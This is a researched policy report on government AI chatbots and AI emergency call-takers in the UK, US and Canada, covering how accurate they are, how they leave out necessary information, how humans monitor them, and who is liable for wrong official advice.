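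Subject experts from GDS and other departments judged Chat's answers, as did an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output). GDS built test sets that pair each question with an ideal answer. The AI judge's measures include factual precision (the share of an answer's facts that are right) and factual recall (the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes). If the ideal answer has five facts and Chat gives only four of them, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%.

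GDS used automated scores mainly to compare versions during development, and had experts examine real conversations. It hasn't published how much each method contributed to the headline accuracy figure or how often the two agreed, which matters because AI judges make mistakes too.

Assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met every standard of published GOV.UK content, so an answer that lacked one necessary fact could fail. By this measure, accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, which GDS credits to its data scientists and to better underlying models. GDS says the inaccurate answers often addressed only part of a question, so many were partly right and some may have been harmless. It hasn't said how many were false and how many were incomplete, or how many could have cost the user money.

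If the 90% accuracy figure comes from the 1,338 answers in the second pilot, sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the assessors' marking matters more than chance. If the figure applies only to the questions Chat answers, then out of 100 in-scope questions about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none, in which case users at least know they have to look elsewhere.

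GDS also reported that 73% of app users found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from only 45 survey responses, so about 33 people found it useful and 29 were satisfied.

### The missing income limit

Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked Chat a series of tax questions for The Times. One was whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. Chat answered that he would stay eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*.

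The scheme does have a limit of £100,000 in adjusted net income, which is roughly taxable income minus pension contributions and gifts to charity. The limit applies to each parent separately, as the Treasury minister James Murray (2025) explained in *Childcare*, a written answer to Parliament.

*The model is not the service* (2026), by the firm Bearing & Course Advisory, adds that parents lose eligibility only above £100,000. A rise to exactly that figure might have left Neidle eligible, so Chat may have reached the right conclusion for a false reason. But a parent in his position with a few pounds of bank interest could be over the limit. A parent who believes there is no limit also has no reason to worry about next year's bonus, or to put some of it into her pension to stay eligible.

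Bearing & Course Advisory gives a milder version of the answer, in which the scheme had no upper limit "affecting them at that level". With that wording, Chat's answer might not have been false, but it would still have left out the fact the user most needed.

A user can catch a false statement if it conflicts with something she knows, for example that a colleague lost tax-free childcare after a promotion. She can notice an omitted exception only if she already knows about it, because every sentence in the answer may still be true. Extra detail can make the omission harder to notice, since an answer that lists four conditions looks complete.

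The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who can't afford a tax adviser, found similar gaps when it tested Chat in May 2026 for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). LITRG asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax. Chat answered that no tax would arise, without explaining that the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving no money.

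Which? asked Chat about tax on rental income, and Chat gave the main thresholds and the registration deadline. It left out that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses, and it didn't mention new digital reporting rules for landlords earning more than £50,000. Chat explained those rules in detail only when Which? asked about them directly, which a landlord who hadn't heard of them wouldn't know to do.

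Some wrong or unhelpful answers are easier to spot. Neidle asked whether he would have to declare £1,300 from selling two MacBooks on eBay, and Chat's answer was that it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this "stupid" because a MacBook isn't subject to that tax. Even a user who didn't know this might notice that the answer didn't resolve the question.

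### Relying on users to open the links

The main safeguard against a misleading answer is the links to source pages, which users can check. DSIT had to describe the human review of Chat's output in its transparency record, and it identified the user as the reviewer. A parent who opens the official page on tax-free childcare, for example, will find the income limit there.

But someone who gets a confident answer has little reason to open the linked guidance. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter heating payment. Chat's answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." The £35,000 threshold for repayment counts all taxable income, so a pensioner who also earned £2,500 from a part-time job would have to pay it back. Further down, Chat suggested checking total income and linked to the right guidance,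 but the group feared that people would stop reading after the first line.

GDS reported that users appreciated being able to check answers at the source, but it did not report how many did so. The links lead only to pages that Chat used, so if its search missed a page with a relevant exception, a user could read every source and still not find it. On Android phones, users who navigate with an external keyboard can't select individual links in an answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*.

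### The minister's comparison with people

Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". The phrase is vague, but if he meant helpline staff, researchers could test the claim by putting the same questions to staff and to Chat, then having experts mark the answers without knowing who or what gave them. Some questions would have to leave out details that affect the answer, because a good clerk would ask for those details before answering.

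The government has published no such test. Its transparency record states that there is "no comparable legacy process" and lists GOV.UK's search and menus as the alternatives. That makes some sense for an app feature that explains web pages, but it leaves the claim about people without a baseline. GDS says Chat scores higher than widely used consumer AI assistants on government questions, but it doesn't give the assistants' scores.

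The claim could still be true. If British helpline staff answered general questions as badly as Canada's tax helpline staff did in the auditors' test calls, Chat would probably outperform them. But the auditors used different questions and a different standard, and British staff may do better than Canada's.

Even a fair test of answers would leave out part of what staff do. Bearing & Course Advisory argues for comparing whole services, since a clerk can look at the caller's circumstances, admit uncertainty or refer the case to a specialist. How often clerks do these things also needs to be measured.

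### Information, advice and the helplines

The government's reply to critics is that Chat gives people information and "does not attempt to provide advice" (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Neidle objected that it gives the impression of providing it. The distinction works for a question about a filing deadline, but it is harder to defend when a pensioner states her income and Chat tells her that she doesn't need to repay her heating payment, because Chat has then applied a rule to her case. DSIT itself describes the answers as personalised.

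DSIT lists no way to appeal against an answer because, it says, Chat makes no decisions. A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Which? explains that wrong advice can bind the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), only if the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a claim based on Chat would be unlikely to succeed, because the app repeatedly tells users to check its answers.

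The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group recommends that users take screenshots of answers. This is sensible because the app keeps a user's conversations for only 90 days, and a mistake on a tax return may be discovered much later. GDS keeps its own logs for 12 months but stores them separately from users' sign-in identities. That protects privacy but would probably make it harder to warn people who received an answer later found to be wrong.

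The government also promises, in its press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, that helplines will remain for those who need them. The same release advertises Chat as "removing the need to call helplines" and cites research suggesting that it could answer up to half of callers' questions. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, says in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that it is unclear whether Chat will add to other forms of contact or replace them. Murray said the purpose was to free up call-centre time and that staffing decisions were a matter for the spending review.

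HMRC, which runs the tax helpline, has signed a ten-year, £500 million contract for a contact-centre system that uses AI to expand self-service, due to start in August 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Capgemini wins another 10-year HMRC deal*. People who leave Chat to speak to a person may therefore reach another automated system first.

### Eleven models without the official pages

The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, tested how well general-purpose models answer the same kind of question from memory. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. They put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four versions of ChatGPT.

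A small language model split each response into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. Precision (*P*) is the share of claims that the reference supports. Recall (*R*) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The results below are for five of the 11 models, without example answers to copy.

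| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The means are lower than the medians because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, yet its mean was 0.81. The models hardly ever declined to answer, so users would have had little warning of the bad answers. In examples given by the Open Data Institute, one model wrongly told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, and another wrongly said that adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order, which could lead a parent to go to court unnecessarily.

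Recall can miss omissions because it counts how many of the model's claims the reference supports, not how many of the reference's facts the model covered. If the reference answer on tax-free childcare has five facts, including the income limit, a model can omit the limit and still get a perfect score by splitting the other four facts into five correct claims. The models made many more claims than the references contained, and the judge marked most of them as supported, so several claims must often have rested on the same fact. High scores are therefore not evidence that the models rarely leave out exceptions.

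GDS's test is stricter because it fails incomplete answers, so its 90% is not comparable with a mean score of 0.87. An answer that gives nine of ten facts and adds nothing wrong scores about 0.95 on the institute's measure, but GDS may count it as inaccurate. GOV.UK Chat also looks up official pages before it answers, which the 11 models did not do, and it leaves far more questions unanswered.

When the researchers showed the models three example answers, six models gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored slightly lower. This is relevant to Chat's design because short answers suit a phone screen but may leave out conditions that a user needs.

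### Results since the launch

GDS made Chat available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026. By the official launch seven weeks later, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot. If all the questions were in scope, Chat would have given about 1,300 inaccurate answers at the pilot's rates.

In July, *GOV.UK app* (Cummings, 2026) reported that thousands of people were using Chat but gave no new accuracy figure. GDS has also not broken down its 90% accuracy figure by topic. Demand is strongest for tax, driving and benefits, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's tests suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, although the group acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Accuracy on tax could be well below the average if accuracy on easier subjects were above it.

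The Home Office's experience with an AI tool that summarises asylum cases is a reason to keep publishing results after a pilot. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that spot checks of the tool in use found higher error rates than the pilot had. Experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

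### Call steering at the benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions plans to use AI one step earlier, to decide where a call goes. Its tender notice, *Conversational AI Platform* (2026), describes a system that would ask callers to say in their own words why they are ringing, then send them to the right member of staff or to "personalised call deflection and/or self-service offerings". The department serves around 20 million people, and its contact centre connects 27 business groups at about 200 locations, so sending callers to the right team first time could save many of them a transfer. TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* cites a National Audit Office finding that the department could have avoided 31.6 million minutes of calls in 2022–23.

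The consequences of a misunderstanding depend on whether the caller still reaches an employee. For example, a man whose benefit has been stopped may call to say that his money hasn't arrived. If the system sends him to the wrong team, an employee will soon hear what the problem is and can redirect him. If it misclassifies his call as a question about payment dates and texts him a link to a calendar, no employee hears from him unless he rings again. Unless the department tracks repeat calls, it may count his first call as successfully deflected from staff.

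The department valued the contract at £23.4 million including VAT, up from an earlier estimate of £10.8 million. In a planning notice, it said it had revised the estimate partly because of a new forecast of how much the system would be used (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025). It planned to choose a supplier by 1 June 2026 and start the contract on 6 July.

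## AI call-takers at local emergency centres

An error at an emergency centre can mean that no police officer or ambulance comes, whereas a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat may lead to a tax penalty. Many US centres use the same staff to answer 911, the national emergency number, and a local non-emergency number for matters such as barking dogs and towed cars. Staff take 911 calls first, so non-emergency callers wait. Some centres have therefore put AI agents on the non-emergency line, and in New Orleans an AI agent also answers a few 911 calls.

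### Two systems with opposite defaults

Police in Jonesboro, Arkansas, tested an AI call-taker for two days in September 2026. They named it Lezle, after a dispatcher who died in 2023. According to Jonesboro Right Now, Lezle asks for the caller's name and phone number, then about the problem. It can text the caller a link to an online form, transfer the call to another office, or log a routine incident so that an officer can go out.

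Lezle took close to 5,000 non-emergency calls in Craighead County in nearly two months, and more than half ended without a dispatcher, Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, citing the local station K8 News. The 56% refers to non-emergency calls over the latest 30 days. Terra Summers, a dispatcher, called the 70 hours of work saved substantial. If the 70 hours cover the same 30 days, the centre saves a little over two hours a day. Lezle takes about 85 calls a day, while the centre handles about 700 emergency and non-emergency calls, according to the City of Jonesboro's *Community Relations* page.

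A caller stays with the AI unless the system transfers her or a dispatcher takes over. Summers said that the trigger words "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" send a caller straight to a dispatcher. The system can also transfer a caller whose answers suggest that she needs immediate attention, and a dispatcher who sees it handling a call badly can step in.

*No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (Orleans Parish Communication District, 2026) describes an AI tool that the city's 911 agency has used since autumn 2023. The tool answers a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Anyone who says anything other than "yes" returns to the queue for a human. Those who say yes hear that the agency knows about the crash, and that they should stay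 on the line only if they were involved or have more information.

The agency published this explanation after the Shreveport Times wrongly reported that AI would replace the humans who answer New Orleans' 911 calls. The newspaper later corrected the story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

The choice of default matters for callers who can't speak freely. A reader quoted in TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) wondered what would happen to someone who had to pretend to order a pizza. In New Orleans that caller would go back to the queue for a human, because any answer other than "yes" has that result. A system that escalated only on a list of danger words would miss the call.

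### What a word list misses

The full list of trigger words may be longer than the three Summers named, but it is unlikely to cover every way callers describe danger. For *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 ambulance calls in Western Australia that call-takers had treated as cardiac arrests. They sorted callers' descriptions into 23 categories, such as gasping, snoring and blue lips. In 92 calls, the caller said the patient was dead or used a phrase like "passed away".

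The largest category was callers who said the patient was not breathing, including those who just answered "no" or "nope" when asked. In those calls only the call-taker said the word "breathing", so a system that searched only the caller's words would miss it. The researchers advise call-takers to listen for meaning as well as particular words.

The San Diego County Sheriff's Office says its AI system analyses the caller's whole statement and puts callers whose requests it can't classify in a queue for a dispatcher (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). Other systems, such as the research system in *Auto311* (2023), transfer calls to a person when their estimated confidence is too low.

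All these systems first have to turn speech into text, which is harder with some accents. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency lines in the Caribbean, cites a study in which extra training cut a speech recogniser's word error rate on Jamaican Patois from 89% to 30%. The typical rate for standard English is below 5%. If errors were spread evenly across words, the retrained system would still miss a single "fire" roughly 30% of the time. Repeating the word may not help much, because the system is likely to mishear the same voice in the same way. People also tend to speak in stronger dialect under stress, so recognition may be worst in real emergencies.

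Errors may also be more common on the words that matter most. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, compared automatic transcripts of Baltimore police radio with human ones. The best of three systems had a word error rate of 48% and systematically missed common police terms, such as the numbers in officers' radio codes. Police radio is noisy and full of jargon, so the 48% figure doesn't apply to phone calls. But a centre that relies on trigger words should measure how often its system recognises them, because its error rate on those words may be much higher than its average.

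A simple protection against mishearing is to ask callers to confirm what the system heard. In Arlington County, Virginia, the AI asks, for example, whether the call is about a storm and transfers anyone who says no, according to Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. This would not have prevented Craighead County's crash error, because the system correctly identified the calls as crash reports but gave callers the wrong instruction.

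### A second crash at the same place

The New Orleans tool also asks callers to confirm, but its question can't distinguish between two crashes at the same place. Suppose a driver slows down to look at a crash and the car behind hits her, 100 metres from it. A witness phones 911, and the AI asks if he is calling about the accident at that location. He says yes because the location is right, then hangs up because he wasn't involved and doesn't realise that he has new information. An operator who heard him describe the cars might notice that they didn't match the first report. A caller could also fail to report that a car in the first crash had caught fire, because he assumed that 911 already knew.

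Other callers reduce this risk. Karl Fasold, the agency's director, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings 20 or more calls. If ten people saw the second crash and each had an independent 30% chance of telling an operator about it, the chance that none did would be about 3%. With one witness it would be 70%. (The 30% is invented.)

The agency records these calls and its compliance team audits the tool, but an audit comes too late to help someone trapped in a car. The tool also removes an older safeguard. Operators try to call back people who hang up while waiting in the queue, which gives them a chance to learn about the second crash. Fasold counts it as an advantage that someone who has answered the AI is "not an abandoned call" and needs no callback.

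The tool was in use during the Bourbon Street attack of January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd. According to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a human, and the attack was treated as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. A human operator might have made the same mistake at first. But this account is hard to reconcile with the agency's rule that the tool answers only calls made near a crash that has already been reported, unless another crash had been reported nearby.

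### False alarms and misses

A handover rule produces a false alarm when it sends a routine call, such as a question about a fire pit permit, to a dispatcher, and a miss when it leaves an emergency with the AI. A false alarm takes a minute or two of a dispatcher's time, while a miss may lead to a death, so avoiding one miss is worth many false alarms. If a centre considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it should transfer every call with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an emergency.

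False alarms still matter because a dispatcher on a routine call can't answer 911. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 callers to a non-emergency line have a real emergency. A short word list catches four of them and also transfers 20 routine calls. A longer list catches all five but transfers 300 routine calls. At two minutes each, the 280 extra false alarms take a little over nine hours. Lezle receives 1,000 calls in about 12 days, so the longer list would take up about 47 minutes of its dispatchers' time a day, or a third of the time the system seems to save.

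Ambulance services already accept some false alarms to avoid missing cardiac arrests. Of the 375 patients in the Australian study, 55 turned out not to have been in cardiac arrest when the caller rang. Perera and colleagues still support treating such patients as cardiac arrests, because CPR does little harm to someone who doesn't need it. Human call-takers miss emergencies too. *Telephone-assisted CPR*, a literature review, reports that dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests, with studies ranging from 56% to 97%.

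Fasold told Axios that an AI mistake on the non-emergency side is "an inconvenience", whereas on 911 "someone could die". But people in Craighead County used the non-emergency line to report crashes that needed an officer, which weakens this distinction.

### How dispatchers found the crash error

Early on, the AI call-taker Lezle told some callers who reported car accidents to file an accident report online. Summers knew this was wrong because "with any car accident, we're gonna send an officer". The error was plausible because people normally report many minor matters online. If a driver had a head injury but felt fine at first, no officer would have been there to notice when she became confused.

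Dispatchers take such errors to the centre's administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. This route is much shorter than the one through Michigan's appeal judges. Taylor does not say how the dispatchers first noticed the crash error, how many callers it affected, or whether anyone phoned them back. The centre could have phoned them back, since Lezle asks for a name and number at the start of each call.

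Without staff who knew the rule, the error could have lasted much longer. A programmer reading the transcripts would have seen calls that seemed to go well, in which someone reported a crash, received the right form and hung up. Each would also have counted as handled without a dispatcher, slightly improving the 56% figure. The next person to notice might have been a clerk processing the online reports, or an insurer asking why there was no officer's report, when it was too late to send anyone to the scene.

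### Keeping staff able to notice

Craighead County's dispatchers work in the same centre as the AI and know when to send an officer. During the September test, the police promised that dispatchers would monitor the system at all times. In normal use, they can't listen to every call and still save time, because listening to a call takes as long as answering it. A major incident would leave even less time for monitoring. Prepared, a company that sells AI call-taking, reports that during a shooting in Galt, dispatchers ran the emergency response while its system handled every non-emergency call. This must have helped greatly, but probably nobody was free to catch a wrong instruction.

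Reading transcripts later is more practical, and dispatchers in Anoka County do this to check the details, according to FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*. San Diego plans to shift some of the work from its dispatchers to ten people who will answer non-emergency calls from home. Their training is shorter than a 911 dispatcher's, so they may be less likely to spot an instruction that breaks a dispatch rule.

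Even an experienced dispatcher has little chance of noticing a fluent mistranslation of a message in a language they can't read. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a 911 centre, in a city of 900,000 people, that used automatic translation for text messages. The supplier had given the staff managing the tool no evaluation data.

### Compared with waiting for a person

Before AI, callers to Phoenix's non-emergency line sometimes waited "a couple hours", a police administrator told ABC15, and some gave up. In Norfolk, Virginia, callers might wait several minutes before learning they should have called another department, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. In San Diego, callers waited an average of 128 seconds for a dispatcher on one day shortly after the AI launch, down from 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier.

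In New Orleans, the AI answers 911 calls only when no operator is free, so those callers would otherwise wait in a queue. Fasold estimates that the agency is about 40% short of full staffing. KPEL reported that under an earlier director, 911 callers at busy times got a recorded message. When dozens of people report the same crash, someone calling about a heart attack has to wait in the queue behind them. Fasold says the tool saves operators at least two hours a day. Carbyne, which makes the tool, claims in *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* that it gets calls answered up to 40 seconds sooner on average. The 40-second figure is marketing, but the tool handles such a narrow set of calls that it is probably safer than leaving everyone in the queue.

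The case for Lezle depends more on how long callers would otherwise wait. A caller on hold knows that she hasn't got help yet and can hang up and dial 911, whereas one who has been wrongly told to file a report online thinks she has dealt with the matter. A three-minute wait may therefore be safer than an immediate wrong answer, but a two-hour wait probably isn't. Norfolk's callers can say "I want to speak to an agent", according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), but this option helps only those who realise that something has gone wrong.

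### Counting missed emergencies

Centres mostly publish how many calls the AI diverts from staff. Kane, who manages operations at Arlington's centre, reports 74,601 automated interactions between May 2024 and February 2025 but gives no error rate. Norfolk's 911 manager told WTKR that AI handles over 40% of non-emergency calls and could eventually speed up emergency responses, but offered no data showing that it had. The New Orleans agency describes its tool as "heavily audited" but doesn't give the audit results.

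Checking a random sample of transcripts would find few misses, because emergencies on these lines are rare. If 5 in 1,000 calls are emergencies, a sample of 200 would contain one on average. Dispatchers could instead make test calls, as Canada's auditors did, and describe emergencies in a range of accents without using the trigger words. If they made 300 such calls and the system transferred every one, the centre could be about 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 1% of emergencies like those in the test.

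## New York City's business chatbot and liability for wrong advice

Dispatchers in Craighead County caught their AI call-taker's wrong instruction because they worked beside it and knew the rule. In New York City, reporters discovered that a city chatbot was giving business owners wrong answers, and the city left it online for another 22 months. An owner who lost money by following its advice might also have had a harder time suing the city than a company, because the law often protects public bodies from liability for wrong advice.

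Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an online portal for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services and generated its own answers from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. The city advertised it as a source of "trusted information" on topics such as complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

### What the reporters found

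Five months after the launch, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, revealed in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that the chatbot was getting basic rules wrong. The examples below come from the full text, which HackerNoon reprinted as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026).

| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
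| Tenants with housing vouchers | Landlords don't have to accept them | Landlords can't turn tenants away because of the source of their income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Cash | A restaurant can refuse it | A city law passed in 2020 requires businesses to accept it |
| Tips | An employer can take a share | Employers can't take tips, though they can sometimes count them towards the minimum wage |

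These errors were plausible. Shops in much of the United States can refuse cash, so the model may have given the usual American rule and missed the local exception. A restaurant owner who had never heard of the 2020 law had no reason to doubt the answer. Some later errors were much easier to spot. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the chatbot, when asked, said a restaurant could still serve cheese that a rat had nibbled.

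The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten of her colleagues asked the same question, it told all of them that landlords didn't have to. An official who tested the question only once could have received the correct answer and missed the problem.

At least one business owner had noticed mistakes before the story came out and told Andrew Rigie, who runs an association of restaurants and bars. Rigie had also seen errors himself. The chatbot's page had a feedback form, and the city said it reviewed questions to improve the answers, but it otherwise deleted the data within 30 days. The city would therefore have struggled to find and warn someone who had received a wrong answer two months earlier.

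### Known faults for 22 months

Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, arguing that developers have to test new technology in the real world. Real users do ask questions that developers don't foresee, but city staff could have tested obvious ones before the launch, such as whether a business can refuse cash. Testing on the public also means that a café owner can be fined for following a wrong answer before the city finds the error.

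Within days, the city strengthened the warnings on the chatbot's page, describing it as "a beta product" and telling users to check its answers and not treat them as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Nearly a week after the first story, it was still telling shops they could go cashless, and it gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour when it was $16 (Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot*). The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take.

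In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's range again by adding material from its 311 service. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes problems from that summer, largely refusals and inconsistent answers. The chatbot told auditors it had no information on how a business should dispose of its trash, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The technology office's own review found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. The auditors' examples didn't include tips, vouchers or refusing cash, so it is unclear whether the city had fixed those answers.

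The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had used the wrong count of questions, and put weekly accuracy in August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out responses it classed as having "room for improvement", and it recorded no inconsistent responses in its August report, although the auditors easily produced some.

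The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 users rated an answer, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfied. The office said negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses, which roughly matches 50 out of 2,200 and treats everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The 71% may overstate dissatisfaction among all users, since annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating, but neither figure shows how many answers were wrong.

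Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said cutting it could save about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a note that its "beta test has ended" (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026)). The reporting led to the chatbot's removal only after an election and a $12 billion budget gap, when a member of Mamdani's transition team who had read the stories suggested the cut.

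### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In March 2024 Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, told a panel that an Air Canada chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that government must not lose the public's trust. The customer had just won compensation, but a person misled by a government chatbot may find it much harder to get.

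*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

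The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that she reasonably relies on and loses by. A claimant has to prove five things:

1. The other party owed her a duty to take care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement carelessly.
4. She relied on the statement, and it was reasonable to do so.
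5. She suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

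The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has had more attention than its legal weight justifies. Hedley (2024), in a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case and never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal could not decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected the airline.

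Rivers based the duty of care on the "commercial relationship" between a service provider and a consumer. A New York restaurant owner who uses the city's free chatbot has no such relationship with the city, so she would need another basis for the duty. The other steps might be easier to prove. After March 2024, for instance, the city could hardly deny knowing that its chatbot gave wrong answers about cash.

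Some people hurt by MyCity's errors could not have brought this kind of claim because they never relied on the chatbot's answers themselves. If an employer believed the chatbot and took a waiter's tips, the waiter could pursue the employer, but he would first have to know the rule that the chatbot got wrong.

### A welder's lost pension

The leading American case on wrong official advice arose from a human employee's mistake. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, drew a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He would lose the pension if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job in a single year. Before Congress changed the rule in 1982, he would have lost it only after earning that much two years in a row. In 1986 a Navy personnel specialist told Richmond the old rule and gave him an official form that repeated it. He worked overtime,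 went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

Richmond argued that the government should be bound by what its staff had told him. Lawyers call this estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2 in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). The majority held that, under the Constitution, "payments of money from the Federal Treasury are limited to those authorized by statute". Congress had not approved a pension for someone who earned too much, and estoppel could not override the constitutional limit. The OPM, the federal personnel office that Richmond had sued, has since used the ruling to refuse an employee's claim over annual leave.

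*Richmond* covers claims for federal money, so it wouldn't decide a case against New York City. The justices also declined to rule that estoppel can never apply against the government, and left open cases that don't involve a payment from the Treasury. This matters for a chatbot like MyCity because a restaurant owner fined for following its advice to refuse cash would be asking the government not to punish her, rather than asking for a benefit that the law denies her.

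### Why governments should not always pay

The majority in *Richmond* gave several reasons for protecting the government. If wrong advice bound the Treasury, officials who disliked a new limit on benefits could tell claimants that it didn't apply, and their advice would have "the practical force of law". Dishonest officials could collude with claimants. Even unsuccessful claims would cost money to defend. An agency that had to pay for its mistakes might give less advice, which would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer or accountant.

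The majority added that Congress can and sometimes does compensate people itself. In 1989 it passed a law for people who failed to apply for Social Security benefits because an employee had misinformed them about their eligibility. The agency must treat them as having applied on the day they got the wrong information, or on the day they became eligible if that was later. The law refers to misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency. A chatbot is neither, so someone misled by the agency's automated phone line might not qualify unless officials or a court interpret that phrase broadly.

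Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but rejected the constitutional argument. He wrote that Congress had already approved money for the pension programme and that the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out. He doubted that his colleagues would apply their rule to a disabled serviceman who permanently lost his whole pension because of a false official promise.

Some of the majority's reasons are weaker for chatbots, and others are stronger. The majority quoted an earlier judge's remark that no government can secure perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees. A chatbot is a single system that an agency can test on a thousand questions before release and correct for everyone at once. Losing a chatbot that misstates the law would also hurt the public less than losing a helpful clerk. But one wrong answer from a chatbot can reach thousands of people, so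 the possible cost is larger. And if a chatbot's answers vary as much as MyCity's did, a claimant could reword a question until she got the reply she wanted, then keep a screenshot.

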